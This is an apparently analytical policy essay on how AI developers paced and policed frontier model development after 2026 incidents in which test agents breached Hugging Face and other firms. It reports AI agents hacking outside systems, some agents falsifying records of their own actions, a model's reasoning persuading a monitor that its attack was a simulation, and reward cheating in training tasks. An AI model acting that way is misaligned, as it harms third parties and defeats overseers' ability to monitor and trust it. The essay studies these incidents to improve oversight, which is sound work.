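On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The run remained on hold on 26 August. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused any part of AI development over safety.

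It is unclear how much the breach contributed to the pause. Altman said that it had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios, but the company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". OpenAI had also found that its forthcoming model Astra might be good enough at hacking to reach the "Critical" level in its Preparedness Framework. Fortune reports that the framework committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level, so this commitment may also have contributed to the pause.

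OpenAI also extended its automated monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it checks, which is a real disadvantage when competing with other developers.

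OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate somewhat overstates the monitors' effectiveness, because the company had improved them with hindsight. Still, in July OpenAI was already monitoring many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not these tests. In a negligence case, that omission could look worse than the tugs' missing radios, because OpenAI was already using the safeguard elsewhere.

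Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes a similar pause. The company stopped the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning for several weeks and suspended outside hacking tests of unreleased models. By the time it published the post, it had resumed most of the training and all of the testing, with a new system that blocks attempts to escape.

Anthropic had also slowed itself down before the breaches came to light. By spring, it was creating training tasks faster than it could check them for flaws that reward cheating. In April it froze changes to these tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. This is a good example of a company correcting a danger without a public scandal. However, Anthropic overlooked tests run by outside companies, where Claude's break-ins happened.

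### An investigation by invitation

METR called its investigation of OpenAI "an excellent precedent", and in some ways it was, because its researchers saw the transcripts of about 1,300 agents, including the raw reasoning. But OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could remove any non-public information from their report. OpenAI's handling of the breach, including the missed warning in May, was outside the investigation's scope. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable.

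METR also admitted to a conflict of interest, which any investigator who depends on future invitations will have. It didn't want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stood by its conclusions.

The next invitation, from Anthropic, had broader terms. Anthropic agreed to give METR eight weeks, with the option of more, and access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic's employees may also share confidential information with METR. Amodei's idea of a race to the top predicts that developers will copy each other in this way. If they continue to do so, a developer that refuses such an investigation will find it harder to justify its refusal. For now, either company could return to narrower terms at any time.

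OpenAI had no formal policy for telling the public about serious incidents. "Right now we don't have one, and that's the big issue," Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, told Axios in September. He said that he wanted one and that other companies lacked one too. OpenAI's quick disclosure in July, after the victim had already gone public, was therefore a decision that didn't commit the company to doing the same again.

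### What did the breaches cost the companies?

Hugging Face's police report was unlikely to lead to punishment. The federal anti-hacking law that Amazon used against Perplexity covers people who break in intentionally. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 29 September, a public interest law group instead sued OpenAI over the breach, calling its conduct an unfair business practice.

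The next day, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The inquiry was already under way when OpenAI disclosed the breach, so the breach can't have started it (Walker, 2026, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*). On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands, more than 50 pages long, for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and from people at other AI companies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

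The FTC's authority covers unfair or deceptive treatment of consumers, so it is better suited to a company that exaggerates its product's safety than to one whose unreleased model attacks another business. The demands gather evidence for a possible lawsuit and are not a penalty.

The White House responded to the visa applications on 9 October. Its new AI task force declared that all AI companies must report and fix security incidents but named no penalty for those that don't, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026).

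Airlines have much less choice. Under the US rule 49 CFR Part 830, an aircraft's operator must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency, of any accident and of certain serious incidents, such as a fire in flight, even if nobody is hurt. The operator must also preserve the records, and the Board can investigate without an invitation. For lesser mistakes, the Federal Aviation Administration's Advisory Circular 00-46 describes a confidential reporting scheme run by NASA. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless it involved a crime or an accident.

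That protection matters because most near misses are known only to the people who caused them. AI developers are in a similar position, because two of Anthropic's victims would probably not have found out if the company hadn't told them. If companies that disclose incidents are subpoenaed while others escape attention, it makes commercial sense to search less carefully. Aviation partly avoids this by requiring reports of serious incidents and protecting people who report minor ones.

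### Do visible failures correct a race in time?

There is a decent case that the breaches made developers more cautious. The attack on Hugging Face did limited damage, but it led to new safeguards at OpenAI and a search at Anthropic that uncovered break-ins the victims had missed. Both companies accepted delays while they were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). OpenAI also scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra in September, which fits this view. Tan had doubted that a limited disaster would persuade developers to stop racing. The two companies didn't stop, but they slowed down for a while without waiting for a common rule.

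Pessimists argue that people can correct only the failures they survive, because a failure that nobody survived would leave no one to learn from it. The events of 2026 can't test this directly, but they do show how late the corrections came. The attack on Hugging Face began eight days before OpenAI's alarm went off, and Forlini notes that a similar breach could hit a bank or a hospital. By the time Anthropic found the January break-in, the model involved was old, and the company had not investigated it as thoroughly as the others.

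Being small didn't guarantee that a failure would be corrected, either. What OpenAI's staff saw in May was smaller than the July attack and easily survivable, but testing went on. The big changes came after another company had announced that it was the victim. Failures may also become harder to see. Some of OpenAI's agents tampered with their own records, and when Anthropic tried a new monitor on the Mythos 5 transcript, the model's reasoning convinced the monitor that the attack was only a simulation. (Anthropic's separate system for blocking actions as they happen did catch it.)

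The fixes, mostly to containment and monitoring, made it less likely that an agent would escape during the next test, but each company still had as much to gain from reaching AGI first. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra soon after its pause. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" in place of ad hoc decisions to slow down. On the evidence of 2026, a public failure with a known victim can get a developer to repair a specific weakness within weeks. Such repairs are useful, but relying on public failures is a poor way to decide how fast to develop AI, because the pace then depends on which failures happen to become public.

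In September, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of potential security incidents (Mills, 2026, *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*). Many may turn out to be trivial. According to The Decoder, METR has proposed that companies log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious in depth. Such a log would show whether developers also fix failures that no victim has complained about.

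## Can companies bind themselves and each other?

The breaches of 2026 led OpenAI and Anthropic to pause some of their training for a few weeks, but each company chose for itself when to stop and when to resume. A longer slowdown would need promises that rivals can rely on. Rivals have more reason to rely on a pledge if they can see whether the company is keeping it and the company would lose something by breaking it. It also helps if the pledge binds a company only when its rivals hold back too, because then a company that holds back doesn't simply fall behind.

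Anthropic's old pledge to pause did badly on the first two tests. Anthropic judged whether its own safeguards were adequate, so outsiders could not tell whether the pledge required a pause, and dropping the pledge brought criticism but no penalty. The policy had a clause about rivals, but Anthropic also judged whether that clause applied. Such a clause makes a promise easier to keep, but also easier to escape if the company decides for itself whether rivals have met the condition.

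### A request from 1,386 employees

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by employees of AI companies, treats promises that a company makes alone as weak, because each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. It says that nobody yet has the tools to deliberately control the pace of frontier AI development as a whole, and it asks the US government to support an international effort to develop them. Its main concern is automated AI research.

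The list has grown from 1,224 names to 1,386. It includes Amodei, Pachocki, Kaplan, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg and the chief scientist of Meta AI. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

The signatories did not promise to slow down. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because he thought the statement would help establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary, meaning that everyone would know that everyone else knew it. In a stag hunt, each company keeps racing because it is unsure the others will cooperate. A public list of senior names from rival companies reduces doubt about whether rivals want a deal, but not about whether they would keep one.

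Schulman also wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. Fortune reported that the companies would prefer neutral, government-backed rules that would apply to everyone at once and make it possible to verify a slowdown. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, warned that pacing would work only internationally and could make things worse if done badly.

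### Amodei's three steps

Amodei gave two reasons for publishing his plan in September. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The attack on Hugging Face had also made him worry that within 6 to 12 months, a similar swarm of more capable agents could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

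His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in this order:

1. Embedded evaluators: each frontier developer gives a team of outside assessors ongoing, employee-like access. They check that the company follows its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess training methods as well as finished models. Anthropic committed to this step alone and at once, and asked governments to require it of other developers.
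2. Democratic coordination: developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei expects this to need government support, because some forms of it are legally difficult.
3. Global coordination: democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including China, that each side can verify.

The first step does not slow anything down by itself. Its main purpose is to let outsiders check the promises in the second step, which would otherwise be worth little.

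Amodei wants developers to spend the extra time studying today's models, which he considers far more instructive than those of 2023. He believes even one or two more years before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used that time to improve alignment. The public would also have longer to decide how people should use the technology.

The argument depends on lessons from today's models still holding for much stronger ones, and they may not. A slower pace helps with this problem too, since each new model would differ less from the ones researchers had already studied. The argument also depends on companies spending the time on safety, and a speed limit does not make them do so. Amodei acknowledges this, writing that developers must use the time wisely.

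### Three endorsements and a dare

Three rivals backed Amodei within nine hours, according to Berkowitz. Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right." Altman agreed that companies needed to pace frontier development. Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed working through. None of these statements included a speed, a starting date or a way to check compliance, so rivals could not have relied on them.

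Altman was more specific about evaluators, calling them a "great idea" and saying that OpenAI would give them the same access, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He also announced that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Postponing a share sale is a more convincing signal than a social media post because it costs something. But OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time, so the delay may not have cost it much.

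David Sacks posted his dare to the companies the same night to test their sincerity. He said he would suspect regulatory capture or "an election-season psyop" if they waited for the government.

This test is too harsh when applied to speed. A company can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to do it alone, because one company's restraint achieves little in Gan's model. The test is fairer for measures that don't depend on what rivals do. Altman seemed to accept this when he said that OpenAI needn't wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing AI safety. OpenAI and Anthropic have both since let in outside assessors. On speed, Anthropic's prospectus ruled out pacing its development alone, while OpenAI proposed limits that all developers would share.

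### The White House accord

On 29 September, six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using Trump's preferred name for AI. They were Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Amodei, Musk and Jensen Huang. Trump signed too. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes much of the text, which requires four layers of control from companies that train and deploy frontier models:

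1. "Robust internal controls" to monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during both training and deployment. The controls cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and must ensure that models do not hack into systems "in unintended ways".
2. An internal team with the power to ensure that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
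4. An independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. According to Mascellino, they accepted that governments might eventually turn the measures into law, but committed to them either way.

The third layer makes compliance somewhat visible. But if an auditor checks whether controls work as the company intended, weak controls that work as designed could pass. The auditor's reports go to the company's board, and outsiders see them only if someone publishes them.

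The accord states no consequences for breaking it, as The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) points out. Its duties also don't depend on what rivals do. Such a condition matters less here than it would for a promise to slow down, because a company that hires an auditor loses little if its rival doesn't. The accord sets no limit on speed, and Gan concluded that such audits may lower the risk without slowing the race.

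The second layer, the internal team, may be more useful than it looks. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). An internal team with the power to require fixes might have prevented some of the damage. But the accord lets each company decide how much authority its team has over executives who want to release the next model.

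Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". Sacks treated it as a success, writing that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Seventeen days earlier, Sacks had dared two of the companies to slow down, but the accord doesn't call for anyone to do so.

### Evaluators with a desk

Outside testers used to examine a model mostly in its final form, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why this is too late. A model can do harm while the company is still using it internally. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model, and a tester who sees only the model can't judge those. Models also sometimes recognise a test and may behave differently in it. Apollo Research has an interest in this conclusion because it wants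 to do such testing itself. However, the attack on Hugging Face supports the conclusion, since it came mostly from agents running on an unreleased model.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. Six METR employees received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as further evaluators, and describes talks with others, including Hugging Face, as being at an early stage. Anthropic wants evaluators who know how tests of AI can go wrong and who own no shares in the company they assess.

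The new terms are better than the old ones, which applied to a review published on 20 October but arranged earlier. For that review, METR's staff saw only Anthropic's internal risk report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact anything. Anthropic used neither power, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Still, a company with a veto can decide whether the public hears of a bad review.

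METR could state its main conclusions freely in its November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and did so heavily, but METR had the right to say that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. In its review of the August risk report, METR was free to question Anthropic's judgement about the warning threshold.

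This is decent evidence that evaluators can make a company's conduct more visible, even if readers have to trust the evaluators about what the company removed. The consequences of a bad report are less clear, since METR can embarrass Anthropic but can't fine it or stop a training run.

OpenAI began its own programme a month later. The company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the four assessors. The protocols cover disputes, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research describes their access as "scoped" and regards the right to explain its limits in public as essential. Transluce's *Announcing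 an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its staff will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests.

Most people would not call six weeks of defined work employee-level access. Many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of what Altman promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors and pointed out that nobody had forced OpenAI to let them in. He also noticed that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House accord without mentioning Altman's pledge of 12 September. He found it plausible that the pilot fulfilled the accord, but thought it did not meet the pledge.

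If Mowshowitz is right, the accord OpenAI signed was easier to meet than the demanding promise Altman had made in public on the same subject seventeen days earlier, and the company could then measure itself against the accord instead. A weak common standard can therefore lower what a company expects of itself, even though the company remains free to do more. The pilot may yet lead to fuller access, which would make this reading too pessimistic.

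### Should the companies police themselves?

Amodei's model for embedded evaluators is banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside a bank alongside its employees. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that those supervisors are there only because the government requires it and threatens severe fines. Without that threat, he expects embedded evaluators to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in an accounting scandal.

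Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that an evaluator who does similar work alongside Anthropic's staff for a fifth of the salary will eventually apply for one of those jobs. If evaluators instead earn as much as Anthropic's staff, he argues, the money will probably come from people with a stake in Anthropic. He also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who thinks METR has too few staff and too little independence, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

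Karpf believes Amodei's concern is genuine but secondary to his commercial ambitions, since Anthropic was going ahead with its share sale. He adds that all the proposals would benefit Anthropic, which already does much of what it wants the government to demand of others.

Part of this is unfair to Amodei, who asked governments to require evaluators at every frontier company and has since set out principles for legislation. Wanting a rule that one already follows isn't suspicious in itself, because a company that thought a practice important would probably adopt it first. METR takes no payment for its assessments, and its November reports show that it will contradict its host in public. Cooling-off periods like OpenAI's, if long enough, may also slow the movement of evaluators into the companies they assess.

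Gyges's point about revocable access is harder to answer. An evaluator who can stay only as long as the company wishes has a reason to be tactful, and METR has admitted that wanting companies to keep inviting investigators affected some of its drafting. The best reply is that in late 2026 the White House was telling companies to police themselves, so the alternative to invited evaluators was mostly no evaluators. Invited evaluators are also working out how to do evaluations that a later law could require. The danger is that such a law would also copy the current terms of access, including the company's right to redact.

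Karpf sees an option besides self-policing and waiting for new laws. He cites Lina Khan, a former head of the FTC, who argues that the agency could already do much more to hold AI companies liable for the harm their products cause.

### When slowing down together is illegal

A company can slow down alone without anyone's permission, but agreeing with its rivals to slow down may break the law, as *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) explains. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts treat some of these, such as price-fixing, as illegal regardless of their benefits. They judge most others by the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits for competition against the harm. Even this test is awkward for a pause, since the main benefit of a pause is safety rather than competition.

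Developers could agree to warn each other when a model fails a safety test, and to stop developing that type of model until adequate safeguards are in place. Felstead thinks this could be the most useful safety measure available. But a court could easily see it as an agreement among competitors to restrict output, which is one of the things the Sherman Act was meant to prevent.

Antitrust law is therefore least likely to block the promises that do least to slow the race. A company's own decision to hold back isn't an agreement, so Section 1 doesn't apply to it. A mutual promise, in which each company holds back because the others do, works better in models of the race but worries antitrust lawyers. Uncertainty about the law may be enough to stop companies from making one. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models they had already released, and Felstead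 suspects that fear of regulators may have been the reason.

Antitrust law has good reasons to be suspicious. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which is also what members of a cartel want. An honest pause should be tied to a specific danger, have an end date and be open to outside review. Felstead's proposals try to build in such conditions:

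| Proposal | What it would do | Would it protect a joint slowdown? |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act | The Act already puts joint research under the rule of reason and limits damages to the actual loss, instead of three times the loss | Only if Congress changes it, because it excludes agreements to restrict output. Felstead would allow temporary, reviewable ones that reduce a specific risk |
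| Copy the exemption in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Let developers share information about dangers and defences | No, but it would protect warnings about failed tests |
| Issue new guidelines for collaboration between competitors | Tell companies which kinds of safety work regulators are unlikely to challenge | Perhaps, though guidelines are weaker protection than a statute |
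| Ask the Justice Department for a business review | Give companies the department's view of a particular plan in advance | Perhaps, one plan at a time |

The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines in December 2024. Andrew Ferguson voted against the withdrawal and later became the FTC's chair, so Felstead sees some hope of new guidelines. A business review would probably be the quickest way to learn how the Justice Department would treat a real proposal. The limits that Altman and Brockman suggested in November would be a good candidate for review, since rivals would be agreeing on how capable their products may become.

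### Promises with conditions

OpenAI's Charter has for years promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. The Charter suggests a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. Felstead points out that the Charter doesn't define either condition in measurable terms. He also thinks that keeping the promise could raise antitrust problems, because the other project would presumably have to agree to the help.

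OpenAI's leaders were talking openly about the arrival of AGI in 2026, and the company was still competing with Anthropic. OpenAI could say that no suitable project was ahead of it. Outsiders can't disprove this, so a rival would be unwise to rely on OpenAI's promise to stop competing.

A more useful pledge would specify what is measured, which rivals it depends on and who checks compliance. For example, a developer could promise to keep its models' progress below an agreed rate for six months, as long as evaluators at four named competitors confirm that those companies are doing the same. If the developer broke its pledge, the others would speed up again, which would penalize it without any court. This threat sustains pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, and it works only if the evaluators notice a breach quickly.

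Such pledges become fragile as the number of companies grows. If five developers each independently have a 90% chance of complying, the chance that all five comply is 59%. A sensible pledge would survive a breach by a company that is far behind and end only when a breach threatens someone's lead. Companies would also need a measure of progress they all accept. OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to publish perplexity figures, but any pledge based on perplexity would be open to Kaplan's objection that a company could improve its models in other ways.

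### The windfall clause

Another kind of promise makes winning the race to AGI less valuable without limiting how fast companies develop it. Under a windfall clause, a company commits to give away a large share of its profits if they ever become extraordinarily large. Few companies will ever earn that much, so signing costs little today, but a signatory that won the race would keep less of its profits.

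In the earlier example from Bova, Müller and Harack's model, a pledge to give away half of the prize cut the risk of disaster from 60% to 20%. A pledge of 60% lowers the effective enmity to 0.2, equal to the lead, so the leader can choose to be completely safe.

The model also implies that the leader could make this pledge alone. The second team cuts its precautions because it doesn't want the leader to win, and it would mind losing less if the leader were going to give most of the prize away. Adopting a windfall clause alone therefore gives rivals less reason to try to overtake the leader, unlike slowing down alone, which gives them a chance to do so.

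The pledge also does fairly well on the tests of credibility. A company's profits appear in its audited accounts, and if it signs a contract with the recipients, they can sue for the money. But payment falls due only after the company has become extremely rich, when it can best afford to fight the contract or persuade a government to cancel it. Giving the recipients shares in advance would be harder to reverse, though it would cost more now and investors might object.

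The model also assumes that the teams are competing for something they can share. Money is easy to share, but the leaders of AI companies say they also worry about who will control AGI. A developer that believes its rivals are more likely to cause a catastrophe would have a reason to build AGI first, even if it had promised to give away all the money it made.

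## What can law add, and could it limit speed?

Unlike a pledge, a law binds even companies that don't agree to it, and a government can fine those that break it. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union all have laws on the most capable AI models, but none limits how fast developers may improve those models.

### The laws so far

The American laws apply to large frontier developers, while the EU's rules apply to general-purpose models that pose what the AI Act calls "systemic risk". California and the EU determine which developers or models are covered partly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

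| Law | Who is covered | Main duties | Outside audits | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new frontier model, report incidents, protect whistleblowers | None required | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report incidents, register with the state | None required | January 2027 |
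| Illinois's SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Similar to the other two states' duties, plus audits | Every year from 2028 | January 2027 |
| The EU's AI Act | Developers that offer a model with systemic risk in the EU; the Act presumes such risk above 10²⁵ operations | Test models, reduce serious risks, guard against theft, report serious incidents | The European Commission can evaluate models itself | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |

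California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York allows 72 hours. The AI Act requires reports "without undue delay", and its voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

The fines differ far more. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, and New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion, roughly the rate forecast for Anthropic by mid-2026, takes in $1 million in about ten minutes. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is more. For the same company, 3% would be $1.5 billion.

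These rules mostly govern conduct. The EU also has some power over release, because the Commission can tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model and can fine developers that refuse. Illinois's law is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

SB 53 covers models that a company uses only internally. A large developer's framework must address the risks of internal use, and the company must regularly send summaries of its risk assessments to the state. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, which is a serious gap if the most dangerous period comes before release.

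None of the four laws deals specifically with agents. A frontier developer's duties still apply when its model runs as an agent, but they mostly don't cover a company that builds a shopping agent on someone else's model. The AI Act separately requires that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, but doesn't require an agent like Comet's to identify itself to a website.

California's definition of an incident is also narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it kills or injures someone. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring can count without any injury, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and reveals a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they attacked Hugging Face, but some falsified records of their own actions. Lawyers could therefore argue either way about whether OpenAI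 had to report the attack.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains why Anthropic supported such modest state laws. In 2023 and 2024, nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take, so a stricter law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. Disclosure would supply the evidence for better rules later, and by June 2026 he thought that evidence was available.

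### What Anthropic has asked Congress for

The United States has no comparable federal law. Legislation has largely stalled, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). The White House accord makes only what Basu calls a "vague reference" to future laws.

In June, Amodei suggested copying the Federal Aviation Administration, which can keep an unsafe airliner on the ground. Outsiders would test models above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The testers would work for a government agency or private organisations that the government authorised and inspected. If they found an unacceptable risk, the government could block the model's deployment.

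On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would require no licence for evaluators and would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Both provisions were weaker than what Amodei had proposed in June. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The draft would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and that it would be rewritten.

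The court test is the draft's most serious weakness. A regulator might have good evidence that a company can't monitor its new model but be unable to prove that a catastrophe is imminent. By the time the regulator could prove that, it might be too late to block the model.

On 30 November, Amodei set out five principles for legislation, which Stanton summarises:

1. Risk assessment: a company assesses the risks whenever it starts training a new frontier model or deploys one internally. It also discloses serious incidents.
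2. Testing: government agencies, or organisations they license, test every frontier model. The government can block internal training and deployment as well as commercial releases, through a defined process that guards against arbitrary decisions.
3. Embedded evaluators: every frontier developer has to let them in.
4. A limit on self-improvement: a much more capable new model has to wait before it can help to improve its successors.
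5. Pacing: the law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Licences are included again, and the power to block now covers training as well. The last two principles would limit speed, which none of the existing laws does.

Radar Digital's *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (2026) reports a proposed legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself as an experiment, and Amodei said the wait could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The company also delayed training its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment. Anthropic has therefore slowed down unilaterally more than Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus had suggested it would, though two months is a short delay.

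The length of the wait matters a lot. Suppose a developer finishes a much better model every 90 days. With a 14-day wait, the newest model can still help with research for 76 days before the next one is finished. With a 90-day wait, it can't help until its successor is ready, so AI still speeds up AI research, but the developer is always using the previous model.

A waiting period restricts in-house use of a model, which release conditions don't. Under Amodei's fourth principle, a company could sell a new model that was safe enough to sell, but would have to wait before using it to build the next one.

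### What perplexity measures

Amodei's fifth principle requires a way to measure how fast capabilities are growing. Altman and Brockman suggested one on the same day. Constantin reports that they call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". They want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, and later limits to loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve.

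A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. If a phrase has three tokens and the model gave the ones that actually appeared probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64. With three tokens, perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. On average, the model's uncertainty was the same as in a choice between four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each correct token a probability of 1/2 would score 2, and a perfect one would score 1.

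Researchers usually quote the natural logarithm of this number, called log-perplexity or pretraining loss. A perplexity of 4 is a loss of about 1.39, and a perplexity of 2 is a loss of about 0.69.

Pachocki argues that most techniques in modern AI only harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict huge amounts of text (*Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026). If so, better prediction should be an early sign of new abilities, including ones nobody has thought to test for. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.7 (quoted in Davidmanheim, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, 2026). He proposes that developers agree not to cross a limit until they reach a concrete monitoring milestone, such as a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning.

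OpenAI's figures suggest that such limits could become relevant soon. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines the company's loss scores for 13 models, measured on text from its own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. This means that the typical probability the models give to the correct token used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by about 17%.

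The test data may exaggerate the change. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the researcher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that the text sample was small.

### What a perplexity limit would miss

Kaplan's main objection is that the score does not account for reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on his reply, gives his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, another reasoning model, but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

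OpenAI's history makes the problem look even worse. Mowshowitz points out that pretraining scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Nearly all of the progress came from later stages of training, so a perplexity limit set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 might have allowed almost all of it.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much a limit would slow progress now. It uses perplexity and release date to predict the Epoch Capabilities Index scores of 19 downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with equal perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best downloadable models overall. So about 52% of the progress would have continued without any improvement in perplexity (plausible range 35% to 75%).

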